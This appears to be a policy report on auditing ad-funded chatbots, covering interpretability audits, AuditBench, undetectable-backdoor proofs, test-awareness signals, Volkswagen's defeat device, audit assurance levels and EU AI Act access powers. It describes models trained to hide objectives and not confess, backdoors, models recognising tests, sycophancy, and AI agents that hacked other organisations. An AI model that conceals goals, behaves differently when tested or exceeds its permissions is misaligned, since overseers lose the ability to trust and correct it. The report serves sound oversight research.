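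The three successes out of four are weaker evidence for opening up the weights than they appear, because later experiments on the same model suggest that access to the training data mattered a great deal. AI agents repeated the audit with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into simpler features, ideally one for each recognisable concept. The agents succeeded when the autoencoder had learned its features from text that included the fictitious documents, and failed when it had learned them from other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that such a tool is mainly an elaborate way of searching the training data for incriminating material.

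They then tried to separate the two sources of evidence. A natural language autoencoder consists of two further copies of the model, both modified. The first turns an activation into a written explanation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. Training reduces the error between the two:

error = (original activation − rebuilt activation)²

An activation is harder to rebuild from an explanation that leaves out important information. This time the agents had no access to the fictitious documents through either the tool's training or the audit.

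Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the new tool identified the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents that had only other tools. An auditor could therefore extract evidence of the motive from the weights without the training data, although the best agents still failed more than four times out of five.

When the agents could search the pretraining text, which contained the fictitious documents, they often looked up "reward model" and found the study almost at once, so the new tool added nothing. Agents that also received data from later training stages did worse because they expected to find the cause in those stages and spent most of their time searching them.

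Training data is the better evidence when it contains an incriminating document and the inspector looks in the right place. An advertising term in the reward might leave no such document, because it would be a number in a formula and the training conversations could look ordinary. Anthropic likewise says that there may be no specific data responsible for a model's misbehaviour.

Without documents, the weights could also be harder to interpret. The altered Haiku had learned about its own biases from the fictitious study, and explanations of its activations sometimes named the study. A model that received higher scores for answers that happened to earn money may not have any internal concept of revenue or sponsors. An inspector might find that it had become more likely to recommend loans but see nothing in its activations to explain why.

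The written explanations can also be wrong. In one case, the tool described phrases that did not appear in the text. Anthropic looks for recurring themes and seeks other evidence before relying on the explanations. The tool produces hundreds of tokens for each activation it explains, so running it over every word of long conversations would be impractical.

It has still proved useful on models that the company was preparing to release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Having both the weights and the data made the diagnosis easier than it would have been with either alone.

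Activations can also help with the risk that a model may recognise a test, a problem that outside testers cannot solve. Using its tool, Anthropic found signs that Claude took problems in a well-known coding benchmark for a test 26% of the time, compared with less than 1% for real conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, these signs generally became less frequent. An inspector could use the same method to check whether a made-up tenant was convincing.

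### When chatting works better

AuditBench, a set of 56 models, allows a broader comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained it not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned the model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tools 16 times.

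With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box, with success rates of 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. They use a second AI model to write many varied prompts and collect the responses. The best tool gives the tested model plain text to continue, without the usual chat format. The second-best has the tested model write the user's next message, and the third supplies the opening words of the tested model's answer.

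Tools that used the weights did less well. On the group of models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering the models towards honesty was the worst approach, with a success rate of 22.3%, because the steered models tended to confess to faults they did not have, which gave the investigator false leads.

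Some of the behaviours resemble what an ad-funded company might encourage. The investigator reliably detected flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond just by chatting, because the models showed these in ordinary answers. Another model gave purely positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally, which is closer to favouring sponsors only when users are vulnerable. None of the white-box tools helped the investigator detect this behaviour. Having the model write the user's messages helped in 14 or 15 runs out of 16, because the model began inventing users who worked at Anthropic.

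Access to the weights did help in another case. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. Chat alone revealed this in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised that to 8 and a tool that answers questions about activations to 14, but two of the black-box tools reached 15.

These results weaken the claim that an inspector must have the weights, but they do not show that an ordinary account is enough. Removing the chat format or dictating the start of an answer requires more control than a chatbot app gives its users. A company could provide that control through a special interface without revealing the weights, and a regulator might learn more from that interface than from the weights.

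The comparison may also understate the value of white-box methods. Some tools found good evidence that the investigator failed to use, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between tools to narrow as AI investigators improve. The task was also open-ended, whereas a regulator checking for sponsor bias knows roughly what to look for. The black-box tools' gains came mostly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Reward training is probably more like learning from demonstrations, where the gains were modest and largely disappeared when models were trained harder not to confess. None of the experiments involved advertising.

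### Behaviour that nobody can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some planted behaviours cannot be found by any practical inspection. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The firm secretly designs the program so that changing a few digits in an application guarantees approval, and could then charge applicants for making the change. The program still performs well on all the bank's tests.

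A backdoor of this kind needs a secret key, which allows its holder to turn any input into a slightly altered one that changes the output. It counts as undetectable if every test that runs in a reasonable time satisfies:

| P(test flags the backdoored model) − P(test flags an honest model) | ≤ a negligible amount

In other words, no such test does noticeably better than guessing. Like much of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems.

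The result has two versions, with very different consequences for inspectors. The first applies to any model but only to black-box tests. Because it uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce, outsiders cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original. That guarantee no longer holds once an inspector can look at how the model works, so this version is a reason to grant access.

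The second theorem holds even when the inspector has the weights and the training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for certain simple networks that begin with randomly chosen features, not for the large language models behind chatbots. The dishonest trainer follows the normal procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers.

An undetectable backdoor would poorly suit a company tuning its chatbot for revenue. The backdoor must leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged on ordinary inputs, or a simple test would expose it. But advertising optimisation earns money only if it changes what the chatbot tells large numbers of ordinary people. Those people also lack the secret key that triggers the backdoor. The company could add a key to their conversations itself, but an inspector who saw the full input could find it.

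A later proof covers something closer to commercial training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a trainer who teaches a model when to misbehave using labelled examples, including examples of which answers raters prefer. Any procedure that can teach the rule this way is also a way to learn it from examples, so an inspector with the weights and as many examples as the trainer used could run the procedure again and recover the rule. The trainer cannot install a rule that is too complicated to learn. Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters produced no backdoor that both worked and resisted recovery.

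If a company's preference data taught its chatbot to favour sponsors whenever a user seemed short of money, an inspector could in principle reconstruct that rule. But the inspector would first need enough conversations in which the rule applied, and Kaneko points out that the weights do not supply those. The proof also does not cover backdoors that someone writes directly into the weights.

A company determined to deceive its regulator might therefore succeed, and inspectors who find nothing wrong in the weights cannot rule this out. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training process instead, but consider this much harder when the trainer also supplies the expertise, as a chatbot company does. The theorem gives no reason to think that inspection is hopeless in the more likely case of a company that gradually lets revenue influence its training.

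### How well researchers could read a model by late 2026

For years, researchers doubted they could understand a language model from its individual neurons, because each one seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In 2023, a project that Nick Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. Later tools, such as sparse autoencoders, therefore tried to separate these mixed responses before interpreting them.

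That view changed considerably during 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that researchers could trace a model's calculations through about as few neurons as sparse-autoencoder features. Later that year, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, says the 90% figure is rough and depends on what counts as one job. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that short descriptions of neurons can predict when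 they will fire.

Researchers at Anthropic reached a compatible conclusion by examining what neurons contribute to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in an open Llama model adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems incoherent if one studies only the texts that activate it, but makes sense once one sees that it adds the same name each time.

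The neuron auctions that Yun and colleagues proposed use a brand score to find neurons that promote a particular brand. An inspector could use the same score to check whether a sponsor's neurons had become more active in conversations about hardship. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a model before and after fine-tuning and found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. The comparison needs no extra training or labelled examples, so it takes fewer resources than most alternatives.

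However, they worked on open models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire on the forum LessWrong, notes that outsiders cannot tell whether the results apply to companies' unpublished designs, though it expects at least some to. There is also a more basic limit. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, and a slight preference for one lender may be spread out in the same way. An inspector could understand every neuron involved and still have to run the model on thousands of conversations to find out whether the preference mattered.

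### Which overrides leave a trace

Of the five ways in which advertising could weaken a guardrail, two would leave a mark on the answer model's weights.

| Route to an override | Trace in the answer model's weights | What an inspector could still do with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising term in the reward | A stronger tendency to favour sponsors, with nothing to label it as advertising | Measure the tendency and compare it with earlier checkpoints |
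| Launching the version that earns most | The winning version's tendencies, but not the reason for choosing it | Compare it with the rejected versions, if the company kept them |
| Looser placement filter | None | Nothing, unless the company also hands over the filter |
| Sponsored material in the prompt | None | Run the model with and without the prompt to measure its effect |
| Adjusted activations | None in the stored weights | Compare the live system's activations with those of a clean copy |

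Even on the first two routes, the weights are mainly evidence that the model departed from the guardrail. A regulator also has to prove that advertising caused the departure, and evidence of that is more likely to be in the reward formula and the records of experiments.

The inspector must also check that the company has handed over the model it actually uses. A copy of the weights strengthens outside testing because identity tests such as Bruckner's and *API-TAIL* need a trusted copy to compare with the public service. If the two did not match, the inspector would know something was wrong before examining the model's internals.

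A regulator may not need to remove the weights from the company to get these benefits. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors run any tests they like on the company's own computers but cannot copy the weights. For the question about the tenant, the most valuable test would be to run the last checkpoint from before the ads alongside the current one, with full control over the prompts. The old checkpoint is also the easiest item to lose, because a company that has moved on to newer models has little reason of its own to keep it.

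## What would code and records show, and how would a full check run?

Suppose an inspector compares two checkpoints and finds that the newer one recommends payday loans to tenants more often. The company replies that it retrained the model to answer money questions more fully. The inspector can't judge that explanation from the weights alone, because they don't show what the training program rewarded, which data it used or why the company launched the newer version.

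### What the records contain

OpenAI's account of its 2025 sycophancy failure suggests where the evidence would be. Its engineers tested many small changes separately, then combined them into one model. Each change in the April update had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI came to believe that together they might have made the model more prone to flattery. An inspector who reviewed the changes one at a time would probably have passed them all. To see the problem, the inspector would have needed the full list of reward signals for the combined training run, with the weight of each.

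The names on such a list can mislead. A signal called "helpfulness" might come from a second model trained to predict clicks. OpenAI told users that answers are "optimized based on what's most helpful to you", and a company turns "helpful" into a number in the reward definition. The inspector therefore has to trace each signal back to the data behind it.

Settings matter as much as formulas. A feature flag is a switch that turns on part of a program for chosen users without a new release of the software. Suppose a flag relaxes the financial hardship filter for 5% of accounts. The code contains both versions of the filter, so an inspector who read only the code would learn just that a relaxed version exists. The flag's history would show which accounts had the relaxed version and when.

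Launch reviews show why a company replaced one model with another. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Its main safety tests could block a launch, but it used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. An inspector should find out which measures could block a launch and which were only reported. If a company would block a launch over lost ad revenue but only tracks bad advice to people in debt, it is putting ad revenue ahead of protecting those users.

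Documents can also make a case look stronger than it is. A memo in which a manager hopes that a looser filter will raise revenue is evidence of a motive. To establish an override, the inspector also has to show by measurement that the filter then let more ads through to vulnerable people.

### Answer independence as non-interference

Computer security offers a precise way to state the promise that ads do not influence answers. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined non-interference for computers that handle secrets. Roughly, a system has this property if nothing that one group of users does can change what another group sees. For a chatbot, the promise becomes a condition on every conversation x and every two states of the ad system, a and b:

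P(answer | x, a) = P(answer | x, b)

The state of the ad system includes whether ads are on, who is bidding, how much they bid and which ad wins. The condition applies to the whole distribution of answers, so two different replies to the same question do not by themselves prove a breach. It also covers omissions, since a lender's money could make the chatbot less likely to suggest a free debt adviser.

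The size of a breach is the largest difference for any set of answers S:

interference = maximum over S of | P(S | x, a) − P(S | x, b) |

If changing the bids lowers the tenant's chance of hearing about a debt adviser from 70% to 64%, the interference is at least 0.06.

The menu option that lets a user ask ChatGPT about an ad is a deliberate exception. According to OpenAI, that conversation can inform later chats if the user lets ChatGPT refer to past chats, so a sponsor's wording might affect an answer weeks later. The definition can allow for this by counting anything the user has shared as part of x, while still requiring that the bids make no difference.

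### Influence through training

If OpenAI's ad system is as separate from the answer model as the company says, the condition above probably holds for the weights now in use. Independence in training needs a second condition:

P(answer | x, weights trained with ad data) = P(answer | x, weights trained without it)

A company could break this condition without meaning to. Suppose it rewards answers that resolve a user's problem, and counts a problem as resolved if the user does not ask again within an hour. Users who click an ad leave the chat, so their problems all count as resolved. Among users who don't click, 60% of problems count as resolved whatever the answer was. Suppose also that 2% of tenants click the ad below an answer about debt advisers, while 10% click the ad below an answer about borrowing.

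reward for debt advice = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.608

reward for borrowing = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.6 = 0.640

The answer about borrowing earns more only because people click the ad below it. Under the exponential rule from the earlier loan example, a model that began by giving each answer half the time would end up giving the borrowing answer 58% of the time. This could happen even if the ad system and the answer model ran in separate buildings and the training data had no column that mentioned ads.

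OpenAI says that viewing, clicking, hiding or reporting an ad adds nothing to a user's ChatGPT memory. That leaves open whether ad clicks help train the model for everyone. There is no evidence that OpenAI trains on them, and the inspector would need to confirm that it doesn't.

The second condition is too strict if taken literally. A company can use ad revenue to buy computers and train a better model, which will give different answers. Two training runs on identical data also produce slightly different models if they start from different random numbers. A regulator would need a narrower rule, for example that no data about ads, clicks or purchases may enter the reward, the training data or the choice of which version to launch. The regulator would also have to allow for the ordinary differences between repeated runs.

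### Turning promises into testable claims

The first step in a full check is to rewrite each promise so that evidence could prove it false. For example, OpenAI promises not to show ads to accounts "identified as belonging to users under 18", and it identifies them partly with a model that uses the stated age, the age of the account, the times of use and the topics discussed. If the model misclassifies a 15-year-old as an adult, OpenAI can show that user ads without breaking its promise. ChatGPT also shows ads to people who have not logged in, though only ads suitable for all ages. A testable promise would cap the share of known minors who see ads.

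| Promise | Component | Evidence needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads do not influence answers when ChatGPT writes them | Prompt, search sources, choice of model, program that runs the weights | Complete inputs and answer probabilities with ads on and off | Outside-the-box, with a switch for the ad system |
| Ads do not influence answers through training | Reward, training data, launch decisions | Reward definitions, origins of the data, launch metrics, older checkpoints | Outside-the-box and white-box |
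| Safety guardrails hold as well as they did before ads | Answer model and safety filters | Failure rates for old and new versions, history of filter settings | White-box and outside-the-box |
| No ads near personal health, mental health or politics | Placement filter | Error rates on conversations that people have labelled, history of thresholds | Black-box for clear breaches, outside-the-box for the rest |
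| No ads to identified minors | Age prediction | Share of known minors who see ads | Outside-the-box |
| No optimising for time spent | Reward, launch metrics, staff targets | Definitions of every measure that affects a launch or a bonus | Outside-the-box |
| Advertisers do not see conversations | Reports to advertisers, messages sent through ads | Records of all data that leaves the company | Outside-the-box |

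The promise about time spent needs close checking because a company can stop using session length as a metric but keep another that rises with it. An inspector could use the company's past experiments to calculate how closely each launch metric tracked the time people spent. If versions that scored well on "satisfaction" nearly always kept users longer, dropping session length had little effect on which versions the company favored.

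### Following the data

The next step is to map where data goes, including what advertisers send back. OpenAI uses a Pixel, a small piece of code on an advertiser's website that reports what visitors do there, and a Conversions API, which lets an advertiser's own computers report purchases. Advertisers can also supply product feeds and use custom audiences, which are specific groups of people they want to reach.

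The inspector lists every program that reads this information and looks for routes back to the answer model. A product feed is an obvious first check, because if the same catalogue supplied both the ads and the products ChatGPT finds when a user asks for a recommendation, paying to advertise might improve a shop's chances of appearing in the answer. Other routes might lead to the reward or data used in training, or to the software that decides which model serves a user.

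The inspector then checks the map against the code. The inspector can mark all ad data as "tainted" and use software to follow every value that a program calculates from it. If a tainted value reaches the prompt or the reward, there is a path from ads to answers. Some paths are harmless, such as one that carries a shared list of fraudulent websites. The code may not show every path, because an employee can export a table of clicks and load it into a training run by hand. Access logs, which record who opened each table and when, would help find these manual transfers.

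### Replaying conversations

Next, the inspector replays conversations through the complete system with the ad system on, with it off, and with different advertisers winning the auction. Access to the code lets the inspector capture the full input to the answer model, including the system prompt, the user's memory and any search results. If the inputs are identical across runs, and the same weights process them with the same settings, the probabilities of the possible answers will also be identical. One replay can therefore settle, for that conversation only, a question that would otherwise take 13,800 conversations in each group.

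The inspector should still compare the probabilities, because an operator could amplify the neurons associated with a sponsor without changing the inputs. The probabilities may differ slightly even without ads, because of rounding when computers process many requests together. Running the ads-off version twice shows how large those differences normally are.

Outsiders can do a weaker version of this test. OpenAI lets people on the free plan turn off ads in exchange for lower message limits and fewer features, so a tester could compare free accounts with and without ads instead of comparing a free account with a paid one. The tester would still need the company's records to confirm that both accounts get the same model and instructions.

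Replays test whether advertising affects an answer as the chatbot writes it, but not whether it affected training. To check training, the inspector uses the methods described earlier to compare checkpoints, and reads the reward and launch records for the same period. The two kinds of evidence may disagree. If the model's answers have started to favour lenders and no record explains why, the company may need to repeat part of the training without the suspect data. If the records show an advertising term in the reward but the model's behaviour has not changed, no guardrail has been overridden, but the company has still optimised its answers for something other than helpfulness.

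### Volkswagen's test mode

All of this work is wasted if users get a different system from the one the inspector examined. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove two Volkswagen diesel cars on ordinary roads and measured nitrogen oxides, which are harmful gases, at roughly 5 to 35 times the US limit. The same cars passed the official laboratory test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that Volkswagen's software used steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and engine running time to detect when a car was being tested, and then switched on the full emissions controls. The EPA counted about 482,000 such cars in the United States, and Volkswagen put the worldwide number at about 11 million.

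A black-box test exposed the problem at Volkswagen, although critics of black-box testing sometimes cite the case. The university's researchers, who did not have the code, measured the cars in ordinary use, where the software did not detect a test. They could not establish the cause, and Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It admitted to the software after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

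Reading the code beforehand might not have been enough either. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) analysed the engine software and found that the test detector compared the distance a car had covered over time with the standard test cycles. Its documentation described it as an "acoustic condition", as if it controlled engine noise. An inspector who trusted that label would have missed the deception, but could have found it by asking why a noise setting needed to recognise the official test cycles.

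An inspector can reduce this risk by choosing the test accounts and times instead of accepting a copy prepared by the company. The inspector can also take recorded live conversations and calculate how probable the answers were under the inspected weights. If another model wrote the answers, they will usually be less probable than expected. Cryptographic and hardware methods might give stronger proof.

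### What outsiders learned from X's code

Twitter, now X, published much of its recommendation code in March 2023. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes how the program worked. For each request it gathered about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A simple model narrowed these down, and a neural network then predicted what the user would do with each remaining post. The program combined the predictions into a score:

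score = sum of (weight of each action × predicted chance of that action)

Replies had a weight of 13.5 in 2023 and 5.0 in the weights that X published in August 2026. Suppose one post has a 4% chance of a reply and gains 0.10 from all other actions, while another has a 1% chance of a reply and gains 0.30. The first post scores higher at the old weight (0.64 to 0.435) but lower at the new one (0.30 to 0.35), if nothing else has changed. An outsider with the published weights can work this out without running X's systems. A chatbot company could likewise publish the weights on its reward signals without releasing the model.

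But Twitter's 2023 release left out the training data, the neural network's weights and the code that recommends ads. Outsiders could see how much a reply counted, but not why the network expected a particular user to reply or whether advertising affected the ranking. The code also contained labels for posts by Elon Musk, Democrats and Republicans. Twitter's engineers said the labels were used only for internal statistics, and the company removed them. Without records of experiments, outsiders could not check how the company had used those statistics.

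Published code also goes out of date. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* reconstructed X's 2023 system because its data came from that period, although X had released a newer system in January 2026. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) checked its statements about the code against one fixed version. It used Anthropic's Claude models to find definitions and trace references across files, and the researchers then verified the results themselves. This suggests that the size of a company's code is no longer a serious obstacle to inspection.

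The same paper records Musk's statement that X would update the algorithm "every 24 to 48 hours" after the initial release. He also announced a tenfold increase in the parameters of one part of the system, and later said that a lightweight version of Grok, his company xAI's chatbot, would replace the algorithm. Reading the published code reveals less when a trained model does more of the ranking. A chatbot's answers already come almost entirely from a trained model, so published code alone would reveal even less about ChatGPT than it did about X.

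### How much confidence an audit can give

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a general scheme for inspections of this kind, in which independent auditors use confidential information to verify the safety and security claims of leading AI companies. Its scope includes addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm. Auditors would examine the whole company, because separate findings about a model, a filter and a policy may not show that the product is safe. The paper also defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far readers can trust a finding.

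| Level | Length and rough cost | Main access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several checkpoints through an API, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs, some training data, decision records, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
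| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, several audit teams, unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

Brundage and colleagues stressed that the costs are very uncertain. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January they thought level 1 was already achievable and expected level 2 to be by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but only with heavy investment.

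Checking that training was independent of advertising requires at least a level 2 audit. At level 1, auditors could compare checkpoints and switch filters on and off, but they would rely largely on the company's account of how it trained the model. At level 2, they would also read decision records, interview staff, reproduce some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. An audit limited to advertising might cost less than one of the whole company, though Brundage and colleagues give no separate estimate.

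People from Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, three of the four groups that OpenAI later invited in, helped write the proposal. Auditors have an interest in a larger market for audits, but the proposal would also limit their moves between audit and industry jobs, require them to disclose financial ties and have a separate body audit them. The protocols OpenAI announced in November cover some of the same topics, including a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and dispute resolution.

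### When records are missing

A company under investigation may not hand over everything, or may no longer have it. One of the three charges Volkswagen pleaded guilty to in the United States in 2017 was obstruction of justice, because employees had destroyed documents. Records can also be incomplete for innocent reasons, such as when colleagues agree on a threshold in conversation and nobody writes down why.

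Brundage and colleagues suggest choosing logs at random, comparing public documents with private ones, and protecting and even paying whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should treat the refusal as evidence against it, which is called an adverse inference. Financial auditors have similar rules. This discourages refusals, but it helps little when auditors don't know that a document exists.

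Comparing records that different teams keep can reveal some of those gaps. If the release system shows 40 changes to the answer model but only 37 launch reviews exist, the inspector can ask about the other three. Finance and advertising staff may also have kept copies of results that the model team deleted. But an override that nobody intended might leave no suspicious document, so reading records cannot replace testing how the model behaves.

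The company may also control what auditors publish, which limits what readers can learn from an audit. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers provided their most capable internal models and a wide range of confidential information. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers approved which confidential information could appear in the public report. This probably made developers more willing to share. In an advertising audit, the company should be able to keep its formulas confidential without being able to remove the auditors' finding.

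### Keeping up with changes

OpenAI finished rolling out its sycophantic model on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous model on Monday. Even a three-week audit begun on launch day would have spent most of its time on a model no longer in use.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose checking things as often as they change. Auditors might review how a company makes decisions once or twice a year, examine a training run or a new model when it happens, and use software to monitor the settings continuously. A certificate would name the version and settings it covers and would lapse when they changed materially. They acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of a material change for AI.

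The triggers for a new check can be fairly specific for advertising. A company should have to report a new ad format, a new source of advertising data, a reward based on users' behaviour, a looser placement threshold or a change to its ad policy. These triggers would have led to many checks of OpenAI in 2026. Southern counted four changes to OpenAI's ad rules between March and August, and Sponsored Agents and visual ads followed in the autumn. Repeating the whole audit each time would be wasteful. After a new image format, for example, an auditor would need to recheck labelling and placement but would have no reason to reopen the reward records.

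Some protections can run all the time. The company could automatically block any training run that tries to read advertising data, and give the inspector a log of attempts and exceptions. The inspector would then need to check that the block works, instead of auditing every model separately. The block would not catch a behavioural signal that ad clicks had already distorted, as in the example of the tenants, so the models would still need occasional tests.

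Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies than for small ones. Five level 1 audits a year, one for each major update at the pace OpenAI described for GPT-4o, would cost $1.5 million to $3 million. That is 0.15% to 0.3% of the annualised ad revenue OpenAI reported in August, but 30% to 60% for a start-up with $5 million in ad revenue.

### When a clean report misleads

Companies will want to advertise a good result, and users may take it to mean more than it does. How much a clean report should reassure anyone depends on how likely the audit was to find a problem. Suppose, with made-up figures, that there is a 20% chance that advertising has weakened a guardrail, and that an audit wrongly raises the alarm 5% of the time. If the audit would detect a real problem half the time, a clean report lowers the chance that there is one only to about 12%:

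(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.116

If the check would detect a real problem 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 3%, though the two reports might use the same words.

A regulator could estimate the detection rate by testing the auditors. The company would prepare several versions of its chatbot, some with a small advertising term in the reward or a slightly looser filter, and the auditors would have to identify the altered ones. Anthropic's trial with a hidden objective was similar. Auditors who missed most of the planted changes should not certify that a real product has none. Passing the test would be less conclusive than failing it, because a planted change may be easier to find than one that developed gradually.

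A clean report can also cover less of the product than readers assume. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit may correctly find a company's main product well controlled while missing a riskier one elsewhere. A report on ChatGPT's own answers, for example, would not cover Sponsored Agents. In the report, auditors should name the products, versions and dates they examined, the smallest change they could have detected, and the claims they accepted on the company's word. If they replayed conversations but never saw the reward definitions, they can certify that ads did not alter answers while the chatbot was writing them, but should state that they did not check its training.

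## Who has the legal power to demand access?

Regulators, unlike paid auditors, can compel a company to hand over evidence, but only as far as a statute allows. How useful a legal power is for checking a chatbot's advertising depends on which of the weights, code and records it covers, whether its purpose includes advertising, and whether anyone has used it that way.

By December 2026 the European Commission had an explicit power to demand weights, and a coalition of US state attorneys general had demanded records about ChatGPT's advertising. No authority is known to have examined a chatbot's weights to check whether advertising had weakened a guardrail.

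### The AI Act and the answer model

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Some of its rules apply to general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and include the answer models behind chatbots. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, through its AI Office.

The European Commission normally starts by asking for documents. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets it request the documentation that a model's provider must keep under the Act, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Under an annex to the Act, this documentation must include what the provider designed the model to optimise for. If the training reward includes an advertising term, the provider should therefore document it, and leaving it out would arguably breach the Act.

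If the documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can do so to assess whether the provider is complying with the Act or to investigate systemic risks, which are roughly large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Article 92 allows access to source code but does not mention weights.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, allows inspectors to access the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. They can also examine and change the system's state while they interact with it, so they could look for amplified neurons in the live product. They may receive every level of access that the company gives its own employees, or more.

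The Commission can also order a provider to disable any logging that would track the inspectors' access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. That would make it harder for a company to detect an inspection and behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's software did in the laboratory.

These powers are limited to access that suits the purpose of the evaluation, which the Commission must state in its request. They apply to the general-purpose model, whereas the ad auction and the placement filter are separate software. Under Article 101, a provider that refuses access or breaks the rules on models risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

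The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against research groups that evaluate models for the companies, and few others have the necessary skills. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, described the AI Office's unit for the riskiest models as small and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as "thinner still". Before enforcement began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

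So far the Commission has used only its power to request information. It sent requests to more than 30 AI companies in August (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). They covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI and Anthropic received them after their AI agents had hacked other organisations and the AI Office had decided that the documents they provided voluntarily were insufficient. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies, but formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Nothing reported about these cases concerns advertising.

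Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover the hacking incidents, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research. That argument would matter less in an advertising case, since OpenAI shows its ads to the public. But a company might still invoke the exemption to withhold candidate models it trained but never released.

Formal demands for weights will probably be rare. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, notes that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". Companies may also offer access voluntarily. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model in connection with cybersecurity before the enforcement powers took effect.

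### The AI Act and the finished product

The Act also regulates AI systems, meaning the products that companies build on their models. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU changed who supervises these systems in July 2026, when it published Regulation 2026/1744. The amended rule, on the European Commission's *Article 75* page, makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and of systems that are part of a very large search engine designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. ChatGPT fits both descriptions.

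ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* sets out what the office can do. It can order a company to give access to its AI systems and explain them. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. The office can also order a company to keep any data and documents needed to assess compliance, which could save the last checkpoint from before the ads. According to Digital Policy Alert, the new powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

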